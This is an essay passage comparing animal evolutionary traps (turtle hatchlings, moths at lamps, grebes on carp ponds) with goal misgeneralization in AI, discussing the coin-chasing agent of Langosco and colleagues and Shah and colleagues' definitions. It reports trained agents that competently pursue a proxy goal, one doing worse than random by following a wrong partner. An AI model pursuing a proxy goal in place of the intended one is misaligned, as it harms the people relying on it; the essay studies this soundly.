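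Teschner's wasp number 91 is harder to explain. She was working on a steep slope, and she failed six times to seize her caterpillar quickly enough after turning around at the entrance. The seventh time, she took it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned. Teschner regarded this as a new solution, and it may have been, but a single wasp that varies her grip after repeated failures could also find a good one by chance.

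Other work on these wasps shows that they don't only react to what is in front of them. *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several burrows at once and inspects each in turn. Gerard Baerends and his wife replaced burrows with plaster nests so they could change the number of caterpillars inside. What a wasp found on her inspection determined how many caterpillars she brought that day and sometimes the next, so she must have stored the result, possibly for several nests. Using a stored result to adjust how many caterpillars she brings is still far from comparing possible plans, but it is more than the wasp in the story could do.

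### Spiders and bees

The best evidence that such small animals can choose a route in advance comes from *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. In experiments that Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson published in 1997, a spider on a raised platform could see its prey and two walkways, only one of which led all the way to the prey. The spider had to climb down to reach either walkway, and it lost sight of the prey on the way. The spiders chose the complete walkway more often than the broken one, which steering toward visible prey can't explain.

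Later observations of how the spiders look around suggested a fairly simple method. A spider scans along a walkway and turns back when its gaze reaches a gap, so it ends up looking mostly at the complete route and then heads for it. These few rules for moving the eyes may be enough to carry out a small search, since the spider checks whether each route connects to the prey before taking a step and rejects one because of where it leads.

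The evidence from bees is more ambiguous. In 2017, Olli Loukola, Lars Chittka and their colleagues trained bumblebees to roll a small ball to a marked spot for sugar water. Other bees watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls, the only one the researchers had not fixed in place. When the watching bees got their turn, with all the balls free, they usually moved the nearest. They also used a ball of a different color. Copying the demonstrator's exact movements would not have produced these choices. The bees may have understood what had to happen to the ball and found an easier way to do it. Or they may have learned that balls belong at the marked spot and used the first ball they met, which would usually be the nearest. Either way, they solved a problem that bumblebees don't face in nature.

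### Which claim fits which animal

"These animals don't plan" can mean that an animal cannot plan at all, that it does not plan in a particular behavior, or that it learns from the results of that behavior but doesn't predict them. The evidence differs a good deal among the animals discussed so far.

| Animal | Claim that the evidence supports | How strong the support is |
|---|---|---|
| Moths at lamps | They don't plan their circling | Good: their posture and the steering rule account for it |
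| Turtle hatchlings | They don't plan the crawl | Good: the brightness of the horizon and the shape of the dune explain its direction |
| Beetles on bottles | They probably don't plan their mating attempts | Weak: biologists have observed few males and tested little |
| Gull chicks | They learn what to peck at, and probably don't plan their pecking | Good for learning, weak for the absence of planning |
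| Adult gulls | They probably don't plan which egg to retrieve first | Moderate: features add up in a regular way, and experience changes some choices |

The evidence doesn't show that any of these animals is completely unable to plan. Researchers studied moths at lamps, not moths looking for nectar or returning to a place they knew. An insect's small brain doesn't rule out planning either, since jumping spiders also have small brains and appear to plan routes. A newly emerged turtle hatchling, however, has never seen the beach or the sea, so it would need some inherited knowledge of what lies in each direction to plan its route. Nobody has reported a result that requires this explanation, though adult turtles may well be able to do things that hatchlings can't.

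Gull chicks show why learning should not count as planning. Their pecking can improve with experience as long as food strengthens whatever response came just before it. The chick doesn't need to imagine being fed. This kind of learning could free an animal from a trap, but only if the animal survives the mistakes it learns from.

### Learning a way out

In *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019), Greggor, Trimmer and colleagues argue that the ability to learn is often not enough for an animal to escape a trap. They divide learning into four steps: perceiving a cue, responding to it, experiencing an outcome, and adjusting behavior to that outcome. A trap can block any of these steps. Muddy water, for example, keeps fathead minnows from seeing new predators well enough to learn about them.

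In some traps an animal can make only one mistake, because the mistake kills it or because it makes that choice only once in its life. A turtle hatchling that dies on a road learns nothing useful, and neither does one that reaches the sea, since it won't make the same crawl again. In other traps the animal survives but never finds out what went wrong. Greggor, Trimmer and colleagues give the example of a frog that lays its eggs in a pond and leaves. If the pond dries up and the tadpoles die, she can't learn from this to choose a deeper pond next time. Mayflies that lay on asphalt have both problems, because they live only briefly as adults and don't stay to see their eggs die.

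A beetle that mounts a bottle has a better chance to learn, because it may survive and meet another. But it would need to sense the failure soon enough to connect it with the bottle, and no one seems to have tested whether a male that has left one bottle is less likely to mount the next. Even if a moth could learn that lamps are bad, avoiding them would require it to change how it holds its body in flight, as well as where it chooses to go.

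An animal's history of rewards also affects how fast it learns. Suppose one animal usually finds food on half its visits and another on 90% of them. (These numbers, and those in the next paragraph, are invented.) The first has about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row by bad luck, while the second has a one in 100,000 chance. If the food disappears for good, five failures are therefore strong evidence of a change for the second animal but could be ordinary bad luck for the first. Psychologists call the first animal's greater persistence the *partial reinforcement effect*. Animals whose rewards were always patchy should be among the slowest to abandon an option that has turned bad.

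The opposite mistake, avoiding something good, is hard to correct because the animal never finds out what it is missing unless it tries the option now and then. Suppose a familiar feeding place always gives 5 units of food, while another gives 20 units a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise. The second place averages 4 units, so a single visit there yields 1 unit less on average. But if each state, good or empty, lasts for ten visits, an animal that finds the place in its good state gains 15 extra units on each of the next nine. Averaged over both states, checking loses 1 unit on the first visit and gains 27 on later ones. If the state changes after every visit, checking gains nothing. Selection should therefore favor sampling where conditions change at a moderate pace and a bad sample does little harm. Animals from places full of poisonous prey should be reluctant to try new prey, even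 when it is harmless.

Correcting an error also depends on what an animal generalizes from its experience. Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, die if they eat a large cane toad, but a quoll that gets sick from a small toad and survives will avoid large ones too. Learning can also draw animals into traps. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which takes the adults little effort to get but is poor food for their chicks. To correct this, the birds would have to learn to avoid boats that reward them with food every time they approach.

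The most informative field study of learning in a trap is about red-necked grebes, diving birds that nest on carp ponds in eastern Poland. Janusz Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy*, analyzed 93 decisions by marked birds about where to nest the following year, using records from 1996 to 2014. Farmers stock some ponds in spring with carp larvae about three millimeters long, which are too small to feed an adult grebe but grow into plentiful food for chicks by early summer. Other ponds get year-old carp, the smaller of which feed the adults when they arrive. By the time the chicks hatch, many broods fail because the carp are too big for the chicks to swallow and have depleted the other prey.

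The grebes did respond to failure. After a year on a poor pond, they moved in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 12 of 53 after a year on a good one. Of those 33 moves, 25 were to ponds that had been good the year before. Some birds also gathered information about other ponds and used it. Kloskowski saw 16 birds from poor ponds visiting other ponds late in the season, and 13 of them nested the next year on a pond they had visited.

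But the farmers changed which fish went into which pond, and 26 of the 33 moves led to another poor pond. Only 21% of the moves succeeded in this sense. Good and poor ponds were about equally common, so choosing a pond at random would have given a bird roughly an even chance. Of the 40 poor ponds that the birds had started from, 21 were good the next year, which means that a grebe would also have had an even chance by staying put. (Only seven did stay, and three of them found themselves on a good pond, too few for a reliable comparison.)

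The grebes had learned about places rather than about the fish in them. In natural lakes, where food changes less from year to year, remembering a good place would usually have worked. On the carp ponds, a bird would have done better to learn that medium-sized carp in spring mean hungry chicks in summer. That would require it to turn down food on arrival because of a shortage weeks later. Kloskowski thinks it may be harder for animals to abandon a rule for using past information than to learn what a particular cue means. The study doesn't test whether the grebes plan, but it shows that an animal can gather information, act on it and still end up in the same trap.

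### Evolving a way out

If individuals can't learn, a population may still change because animals that respond less to the misleading cue leave more offspring. How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. Suppose 1% of animals inherit a tendency to ignore lamps and leave 10% more offspring than the rest. These numbers are again invented, and the calculation ignores the complications of sexual inheritance. The animals that ignore lamps would make up half the population after about 48 generations, which is about 48 years for a moth with one generation a year and more than 1,400 years for a turtle with a 30-year generation.

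City moths may already have evolved a weaker attraction to light. In *Reduced flight-to-light behaviour of moth populations exposed to long-term urban light pollution*, Altermatt and Ebert (2016) collected young caterpillars of the spindle ermine, a small moth, from bright towns and dark countryside in Switzerland and France. They raised the caterpillars under identical conditions, called a *common garden*, so that differences between the adults were more likely to be inherited. Then they released the moths at one end of a cage almost six meters long, with a light trap at the other end, and counted how many were in the trap eight hours later. The urban moths' response to light was 30% weaker than that of the rural moths.

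A moth can stay out of such a trap because it is less affected by light or because it flies less. To find out which was more likely, Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, measured 680 of the same moths, frozen since the experiment. Urban males' wings were 3.9% smaller in area than rural males' wings, and urban females' wings were about 2% narrower than rural females' wings. Females with smaller wings were less likely to have gone to the light, and males showed a similar but weaker tendency. The researchers take this as support for the explanation that urban moths fly less.

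If they are right, the city moths fly less and so meet fewer lamps, but the response that misleads them remains uncorrected. Selection might reduce flight more easily than it corrects this response, since the reflex that tilts a moth toward a lamp also helps keep it upright beneath the sky. But the differences in wing size are small compared with the 30% difference in behavior, and the researchers did not measure the moths' eyes, so reduced mobility may be only part of the explanation. In *Moths in Cities Don't Flock to Bright Lights*, Altermatt told Scientific American that he doubted the adaptation could make up for the damage light pollution does, because less mobile moths may find fewer mates and pollinate fewer plants.

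The difference may not be entirely genetic, either. The caterpillars hatched in the wild, so their mothers' condition or their own first days under street lamps could have affected them. Tüzün, De Meester and Hölker (2025), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night*, make this objection to several studies of city animals. Researchers can avoid this problem by breeding the animals in the laboratory for at least two generations before testing them. Few studies have done so. Two that did, one on ground crickets and one on the latticed heath moth, found no sign of adaptation to artificial light. But they measured traits such as body size and the timing of dormancy, so their results don't contradict a change in flight toward lamps.

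More recent studies differ on whether insects have evolved to cope with artificial light at night. Van de Schoot, Lonnoy and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental study on the impact of continuous and dynamic artificial light*, raised caterpillars of two common moths whose mothers came from parts of Belgium with brighter or darker night skies. They found no evidence that caterpillars from the brighter region had evolved to cope better with artificial light. By contrast, *Adaptation to Nighttime Light via Gene Expression Regulation in Drosophila suzukii* concludes from common-garden experiments that urban populations of a fruit fly have evolved to withstand light at night. Tüzün and colleagues report that in the fourth laboratory generation of the same species, urban and rural flies differed only slightly in form and performance but more clearly in how light affected them. An obvious experiment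 is still missing, which is to breed spindle ermines from both kinds of place for two generations and then release their grandchildren in the cage with the lamp.

Selection can also lead a population into a trap, because it favors what works now. In 2018, Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan described an example in a Nevada population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies. Ranching had brought in a European plantain, on which the caterpillars survived better than on their traditional food plant. Over decades, the females evolved a preference for laying on plantain, until the population depended on it completely. In 2005 the ranchers withdrew their cattle. Grass grew up and shaded the plantain, the caterpillars became too cold, and the population died out. Butterflies that used the old food plant later recolonized the site.

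The conditions that had shaped the butterflies' preference were only a few decades old. The butterflies had adapted quickly and well, and Singer and Parmesan argue that the population could have survived if some of its members had kept using the old plant. An animal able to foresee the withdrawal of the cattle might have hedged this way, but selection could not favor a benefit that had not yet arrived.

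### Changing the cue

People can correct an error without waiting for the animals to learn or change. The 2010 experiments on solar panels included a simple remedy: white lines that break up the large, dark, polarized area insects mistake for water. Panels with white borders between their cells were 10 to 26 times less attractive to insects than the same panels without them. The lines cover a little of the surface that generates power, and many panels together could still attract a lot of insects.

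It is less clear why the lines work so well. They cover only a small part of the panel, so the total polarized light can't fall by anything like a factor of ten. Perhaps the insects respond to the size of an unbroken patch. The mayflies over the Hungarian road turned back at the edges of smooth, dark asphalt, as if patch borders mattered to them. Varying the spacing of the lines while keeping the total white area constant would test this.

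Shielding a lamp behind a turtle beach also weakens a false cue. Where the cue is hard to change, people can make it reliable again. If the Polish farmers stocked the same ponds with carp larvae every year, the grebes' habit of returning to good ponds and leaving bad ones would serve them well. Managers can also draw animals to a better option, for instance by broadcasting attractive signals in good habitat, as Greggor, Trimmer and colleagues mention. This works only if the better option stays better for as long as the animals rely on the signal.

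Removing a cue may not immediately help a population that has already evolved in response to it. The summary *Light exposed moths can't find the flame* reports Altermatt and Ebert's caution that moths may need several generations to benefit from efforts to reduce light pollution. If a town switched off its lamps, its moths would still hatch with smaller wings until selection, or moths arriving from darker places, changed the population again.

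## Does goal misgeneralization describe these cases?

On a lit beach, one turtle hatchling may crawl straight to a parking lot while another circles on the sand until it is exhausted. AI researchers draw a similar distinction between two kinds of failure in trained systems. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system still acts competently in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In a *capability failure*, it stops acting competently toward any goal.

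### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program, or *agent*, to play it by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent tries actions and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. The agent started at the left of each level, had to get past enemies and obstacles, and earned a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the agent scored about the same when the coin was invisible, so it was probably getting coins only by bumping into them.

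Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that failed in both ways. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. With a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and did far worse than an agent moving at random. A competent system with the wrong goal can therefore do more harm than an incompetent one. A hatchling that crawls straight to a road may likewise be worse off than one that circles near the water, but we can't check this with Florida's records because they count both as disorientation.

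### What the definitions require

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to be optimizing something else. To decide whether it is pursuing any goal, they compare two explanations of the path it takes, τ. One treats it as an agent pursuing one of many possible goals. The other treats it as a *device*, which follows some fixed rule of behavior without optimizing anything. It counts as goal-directed if, on average,

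p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

where p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path under the agent explanation and p_dev(τ) is its probability under the device explanation. They calculated both for a small maze. A path that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be had a better than 99.9% chance of coming from a goal-directed agent. A path that got stuck had a chance of about 7%.

Shah and colleagues' definition covers any learning system, whether or not it earns rewards. A system misgeneralizes its goal if, in new conditions, it could achieve the intended goal but its behavior fits a different goal instead. They count a system as able to do a task if adjusting it to do the task well would be quick compared with learning the task from scratch. They also chose examples in which the system performs almost perfectly at some non-trivial task. The task has to be non-trivial because every system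 is perfect at the task of doing exactly what it does.

Four conditions follow from these definitions:

- The system got good results in the conditions that shaped it.
- The conditions have changed, and it now gets bad results.
- It has kept its competence.
- Its behavior fits a goal other than the intended one.

Shah and colleagues make the third condition stricter by requiring that the system could still achieve the intended goal. This excludes systems that fail because the new conditions are too hard for them.

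Later work has made some of these conditions more precise. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how situations change between training and later use. It calls a situation *distinguishing* if a system could pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall short of the best possible result by more than some amount C. These situations make up a small share, α, of training and a larger share, β, of later use.

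In the invented example of hatchlings crawling toward brightness, the brighter side was landward on 5% of nights before people put up lamps and on 80% afterward, so α is 0.05 and β is 0.8. (The numbers in later calculations are also invented.) If reaching the sea is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, hatchlings that always crawl toward brightness average 0.95 on the dark beach, which is 0.05 short of perfect, and 0.2 on the lit beach, which is 0.8 short. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a training method can produce a system that pursues the proxy in this way if the method accepts any system whose average result is within a margin ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε. They don't prove that this outcome is likely.

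Even rare situations in which a proxy and the goal diverge can help a system learn to tell them apart. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in new levels. Nights with a low moon over the land may have had a similar effect on the evolution of hatchlings, which can use the shape of the dune when brightness is misleading.

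*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not "low reward". A hatchling that dies on a road clearly gets low reward, but without a definition it is unclear whether a gull chick that pecks at a rod for a minute does.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define goal misgeneralization in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, as part of a study of whether developers can train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. They focus on *robustly capable* agents, which behave optimally after any change in conditions. No animal comes close to this, so the earlier definitions are more useful for hatchlings and moths.

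The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines goal misgeneralization more simply, as a system drawing the wrong general lesson from its training data, and also uses the coin example. It distinguishes this from *goal misspecification*, in which a developer or user gives the system a goal that is an imperfect proxy for what they want.

### Applying the conditions to animals

No designer set a goal for these animals, so "the intended goal" has to mean the result for which selection favored the response, such as a hatchling reaching the sea. Whether selection is enough like training to justify this definition is a separate question. The table omits the first condition because all six responses presumably served the animals well in their ancestral environments.

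| Case | Bad results now? | Competence kept? | Another goal that fits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misoriented hatchlings | Yes, often death | Yes, they crawl steadily in one direction | Reach the brightest part of the horizon | Goal misgeneralization |
| Disoriented hatchlings | Yes, often death | Partly, they crawl hard but keep changing direction | None that fits the whole path | Capability failure |
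| Insects at lamps | Yes, exhaustion, crashes and predators | In controlling tilt, but not in flying | Keep the back toward the brightest region | Depends on the level of description |
| Beetles on bottles | Yes for some males, effect on the population unknown | Partly, they find and mount the bottle | Mate with large, brown, shiny objects | Plausible, but poorly tested |
| Gulls on giant eggs | Only in experiments | Yes, they retrieve the egg | Retrieve the largest egg that isn't frightening | Fits within the experiment |
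| Chicks pecking rods | Hardly, they miss a little food | Yes, they aim and peck | Peck at thin, red, banded objects | Fits within the experiment |

Misoriented hatchlings also meet Shah and colleagues' stricter condition. When the dune's silhouette is high enough, hatchlings crawl seaward even with a light on the landward side, so they can already use the dune's shape to find the sea. Giving that cue more weight would be a small adjustment compared with building a new way of finding the sea. The comparison is only rough, because we can't retune a hatchling the way a programmer retunes a network.

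Whether goal misgeneralization describes the gulls and chicks depends on what counts as a bad result. A chick gets nothing from the rod, so it does badly during the test, but over its first week it does about as well as any other chick. A gull that retrieves a giant model before its own egg loses only a few seconds if it then fetches the egg, but it could lose a chick if the model keeps it from incubating the egg properly. Shah and colleagues sometimes use a clearer standard, comparing a system with one that acts at random. Hatchlings on the imaginary lit beach do badly by that standard because they would do better if they picked a side at random.

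The main uncertainty is what other goal the beetle's behavior fits. Nobody has tested whether males prefer bottles to females, so a male may have a goal very close to the intended one and just mistake a bottle for a mate. He is also less competent with the bottle than the coin agent is with its obstacles, because he can find and mount the bottle but can't complete mating.

### The moth at two levels

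Judged only by its tilt, an insect circling a lamp is competent. Its reflex keeps correcting its tilt as it does under an open sky, but the brightest region is now beside the insect instead of above it. This looks like goal misgeneralization because the insect controls its tilt accurately relative to the wrong reference.

Taken as a whole, the insect's flight looks like a capability failure, similar to that of the agent that got stuck when its view was upside down. The insect may stall or crash, and no destination explains its path.

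Both descriptions are accurate, and the first explains the second, since the insect flies badly because its reflex is doing what it normally does. The coin agent, by contrast, runs and jumps as well as before but goes to the wrong place. The rest of an insect's flight depends on its reflex for staying upright, so an error in that reflex disrupts almost everything else it does in the air.

Even the tilt is not entirely a success. Under the simplified steering rule, an insect beside a lamp banks at 45° if it corrects toward the lamp and toward upright with equal strength. That is halfway between the two, so it is not close to perfect at either task. One could say that it minimizes

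k₁(90° − φ)² + k₂φ²,

where φ is its bank and k₁ and k₂ are the strengths of the two corrections. It does this perfectly, but the supposed goal is only the steering rule written in another form, so it is a doubtful candidate for a non-trivial task. If k₁ is four times k₂, the insect banks at 72° and ends up only 18° from having its back to the lamp, and "keep the back toward the light" fits much better. How well the label fits may therefore depend on the strength of the reflex.

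The disoriented hatchling can also look competent when each of its turns is judged separately. When it crawls in and out of a building's shadow, each turn takes it toward the brightest thing it can see, although the turns add up to a circle.

### The frog and the pellet

A misoriented hatchling's crawl fits other goals besides "reach the brightest part of the horizon". Philosophers have long debated a similar ambiguity in frogs. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. These are usually insects, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the brain state that triggers the snap means "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

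If the state meant whatever caused it, a pellet that caused it would be part of its meaning, and the frog could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories that try to avoid this problem by appealing to biological function. On these theories, a state's meaning depends on what the state, or the system it belongs to, was selected for doing. Just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, a brain state could have the function of corresponding to food even when there is only a pellet.

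The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that functions are too indefinite for this. If nearly every small, dark, moving thing near ancestral frogs was a fly, then selection for snapping at flies was equally selection for snapping at small, dark, moving things. The usual reply is that selection favors a trait for the effects that helped its bearers. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so the function of a heart is to pump blood.

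This reply works for hearts but not for the frog. Frogs survived because they detected small, dark, moving things and caught food by doing so, which means both steps helped. Karen Neander gives a longer example, an antelope gene that changes the shape of hemoglobin. The new shape increases the antelope's oxygen uptake, which lets it climb to higher ground, find richer pasture and so become healthier. Selection favored the gene for this whole chain of effects, so we can't tell from that which effect is *the* function.

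Fred Dretske found a similar difficulty in a simpler organism. Some ocean bacteria that need oxygen-free conditions contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which align them with the earth's magnetic field and so direct them down to oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can direct them upward, where the oxygen kills them. The magnetosomes then gave a false indication if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but a correct one if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In the second case, the bacteria died because that direction no longer led to safety.

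The bacteria also appear to meet the four conditions for goal misgeneralization. Following the field served them well, the magnet changed their surroundings, they still swim efficiently, and their path fits the goal of following the field. Some readers will see this as evidence that the conditions are too weak.

### Three answers and their difficulties

Dretske held that a state means what it has the function of indicating. In 1986 he proposed that only an animal that can learn new ways of detecting a thing has states that definitely mean that thing. The bacteria have only one way to find oxygen-free sediment, so we can always say that they detect the magnetic field instead. If they had a second fixed method, such as sensing dim light, we could still say that they detect "magnetic north or dim light". An animal that can keep learning new methods has no fixed list of cues that we could substitute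 for the thing itself.

The learning requirement rules out definite meanings for unlearned states, which seems too strict because many senses work from birth. Barry Loewer also pointed out that learning stops at death, so there is always a complete list of the cues an animal actually used. Dretske later dropped the requirement that a state must involve learning to have any meaning, which reopens the question of how an inborn state could mean something beyond the cue that triggers it.

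Dretske's definition of "indicate" is also very strict. One thing indicates another only if, under the right background conditions, the first guarantees the second. On the imaginary dark beach, brightness doesn't indicate the sea unless the few nights when it misleads hatchlings somehow don't count, so selection can't have favored hatchlings for using it as an indicator.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the part of the animal that uses the state. The frog's system for catching prey helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so the state means "food". The state could sometimes be wrong and still mean this, as long as it was right often enough to be useful. On this theory, the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at the pellet, which is the natural verdict.

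The objection to this account is that it may make meanings too specific. A fly would not have helped a frog if the fly was infected or if a nearby crow had eaten the frog. The frog's state might therefore mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". A hatchling's state might similarly have to mean "the sea, with no hungry fish in the shallows".

Paul Pietroski raised another objection with an invented species, the kimu. They are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb a hill to see the red sunrise and happen to avoid predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favors the state only because it keeps them away from the predators, so on Millikan's theory it means something like "fewer predators this way". Yet the kimu would walk up to a red flag among the predators. Pietroski thinks it is more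 natural to say that they see red and like it. Millikan accepts her theory's conclusion and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. For example, an animal can't see that something is nutritious but might still represent it as food.

The hatchling resembles the kimu. Its response to brightness evolved because that response led hatchlings to the sea, but a hatchling will also follow brightness to a road.

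Neander instead holds that a sensory state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to. The frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutrition. Selection can't have favored a sensitivity to nutrition that they never had, so the state represents a small, dark, moving thing. The image on the frog's retina also causes the state, but Neander excludes it because frogs evolved to respond to the image only as a means of responding to the thing in front of them.

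One objection to Neander's view is that it leaves too little room for mistakes, because it implies that a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has made none. The view does allow for other mistakes. A frog with brain damage may snap at an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark in the relevant way, and that frog would be mistaken. But the cases that concern biologists usually involve healthy animals in changed surroundings.

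None of these answers is generally accepted. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, decades of work have not satisfactorily solved the problem.

### What the hatchling is heading for

There are at least three candidates for a hatchling's target: the sea, the brighter horizon, and equal light in its two eyes. The last is possible because a hatchling may steer by turning until both eyes receive the same amount of light. Which target we choose affects whether goal misgeneralization is the right description.

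| Candidate target | Does a hatchling heading for a lamp seem to be achieving it? | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The sea | No | It has the right goal but is mistaken about the direction |
| The brighter horizon | Yes | It has the wrong goal |
| Equal light in both eyes | Yes | It has the wrong goal, and the goal concerns only its own senses |

Millikan's theory suggests that the hatchling's goal is the sea, because crawling toward brightness helped hatchlings only when the sea lay that way. A hatchling that crawls to a lamp would then resemble an animal that searches for water but wrongly predicts that a shiny road is wet. Shah and colleagues' definition avoids this issue because it depends on which goal the hatchling's behavior fits in the new conditions. Crawling steadily to a parking lot doesn't fit the goal of reaching the sea.

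Under Dretske's 1986 proposal, the crawl has no definite target because a hatchling makes it once, before it has had a chance to learn another way to find the sea.

Neander's theory seems to favor the brighter horizon, since a hatchling's eyes respond to light and not to salt water. It excludes equal light in both eyes for the same reason that it excludes the image on the frog's retina. But the hatchling differs from the frog because the open sea helps make the seaward horizon bright, as no dune blocks the sky there, while a fly's nutrients don't make it look small and dark. One could therefore argue that hatchlings evolved to respond to brightness as a means of responding to open water, in which case Neander's rule would favor the sea.

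### Which experiments would help

Experiments can rule out some targets by separating things that normally occur together. Langosco and colleagues did this with the coin agent, which might have learned either to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Both goals produce the same behavior in training, so the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right, which fits "move right" much better than "reach the wall".

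Misoriented hatchlings often reach a lamp, and many then begin to circle. If they wanted to be at the lamp, they should stop there. Their circling fits the idea that they follow brightness low on the horizon, but it is weaker evidence than the agent's behavior at the wall because circling has several possible causes.

Another test would put two equally bright lights ahead of the hatchling, one on each side of its path. If it heads for one of the lights, it is picking out a bright spot. If it heads between them, it is not aiming for a single lamp. It may instead be balancing the light in its two eyes or averaging brightness over its very wide field of view, and this test would not distinguish between the two.

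Researchers could also test many pairs of cues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects that could differ from the original in color or shape, and recorded which one the agent reached first. They ran 100 trials for each of 276 pairs. They used some of the pairs to give each object a score, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs. The agents' choices therefore nearly followed a single ranking, although nothing in training had required one.

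Shape generally influenced Brown and Young's agents more than color did. But in a test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The color yellow and the line shape had always occurred together in training, so the reward alone didn't determine which one the agent would follow.

A similar experiment with hatchlings could pair high and low silhouettes with different levels of brightness. The test with striped and even surfaces already showed that bright enough light can outweigh shape. Testing more pairs would show whether the hatchlings' choices form one ranking and how much each cue contributes, which would help predict where they will crawl on a given beach.

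No such experiment can determine whether the hatchling's target is equal light in its eyes or the thing outside that causes it. If an experimenter could control the light entering each eye directly, the hatchling would presumably turn whether or not there was a real horizon, so equal light in the eyes will always predict its turning at least as well as anything farther away. By the same reasoning, however, a person walking to a chair would be pursuing a pattern on the retina. Experiments can reveal every step from the sky to the hatchling's legs, but deciding which step is the target requires a theory of what makes something a target.

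Later stages of the journey don't settle what the hatchling's target is either. The cues hatchlings use on land and in the water have little in common except that they normally lead to the open sea, which is a reason to describe the target as the sea. But Dretske's point about fixed methods applies here too, since the hatchling might have several separate responses, each to its own cue, that together happen to take it offshore.

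Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective answer even for much simpler cases. In their example, a mouse in a maze moves toward cheese. It might want this piece or any piece, and it might want to eat it now or have it for later. More tests could rule out some of these goals, but one can always describe the remaining ones in finer detail. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that pulls the mouse in no matter which way it moves. Every path then ends in the black hole, so even a mouse wandering at random seems to pursue it perfectly. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a particular model fits a system. That conclusion may be too sweeping, because the passable wall did separate two goals quite clearly, but the cheese example applies directly to the hatchling.

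### Whether a reflex can have a goal

The best reason not to call these cases goal misgeneralization is that a reflex has no goal to misgeneralize. If someone puts a candle beneath a thermostat, the heating stays off and the house gets cold. It would be odd to say that the thermostat now has the goal of a cold house, or even of keeping the air above the candle at 20°C. It works as it always did, but the candle has made its input misleading. A hatchling that turns toward the brighter side may be no different. The rule and the position of the lamp explain the whole crawl, so we don't need to suppose that the hatchling has settled on one goal instead of another.

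Saying that an animal has a goal can also suggest things about it that aren't true. We usually expect a system with a goal to find another route when the first is blocked, and there is no evidence that hatchlings do this to reach a lamp. If following brightness is enough to count as having a goal, it is hard to deny that the magnetic bacteria have one too.

The definitions of goal misgeneralization concern behavior. Shah and colleagues say that it can occur without an internal representation of a goal, a "desire" to pursue it, or search. They apply the idea to a program that sorted pictures of wolves and huskies. The wolves in its training pictures were always in snow, so it learned to label any picture with snow as a wolf. They suggest that one can interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, although the program only labels pictures.

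If no reflex can count as goal misgeneralization, the standard example might not count either. Langosco and colleagues' coin agent was a *feedforward* network, which turns the current picture of the game into an action and keeps no memory of earlier ones. It is much more complicated than a hatchling's response to light, and it has to deal with enemies and gaps as well as choose a direction. But its habit of moving right could be quite simple. Someone who says a hatchling has no goal because it only responds to what it sees would need another reason to say that the coin agent has one.

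Langosco and colleagues' formal test is of limited help here, because a reflex is a kind of device. Suppose a hatchling takes ten steps toward a lamp. The goal of reaching the brightest place and the rule of turning toward the brighter side might each predict every step with a probability of 0.9, and so the whole path with a probability of about 0.35. If that goal is one of 20 equally likely goals, that rule is one of 50 equally likely rules, and the others explain almost none of the path, then p_agt is about 0.017 and p_dev is about 0.007, so the hatchling counts as an agent. With 50 goals and 20 rules, it would count as a device. The result therefore depends on how likely each goal and rule is assumed to be beforehand, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally hard to decide for goals.

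The label "goal misgeneralization" is therefore reasonable for misoriented hatchlings if it describes only their behavior. It then supports the prediction that they will crawl toward a new lamp if someone moves the old one, but not that they will look for a gap in a fence that blocks their way.

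## What the cases show about pursuing a proxy without planning

An animal can head competently for the wrong thing without working out how to get there. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favored these responses because they increased fitness.
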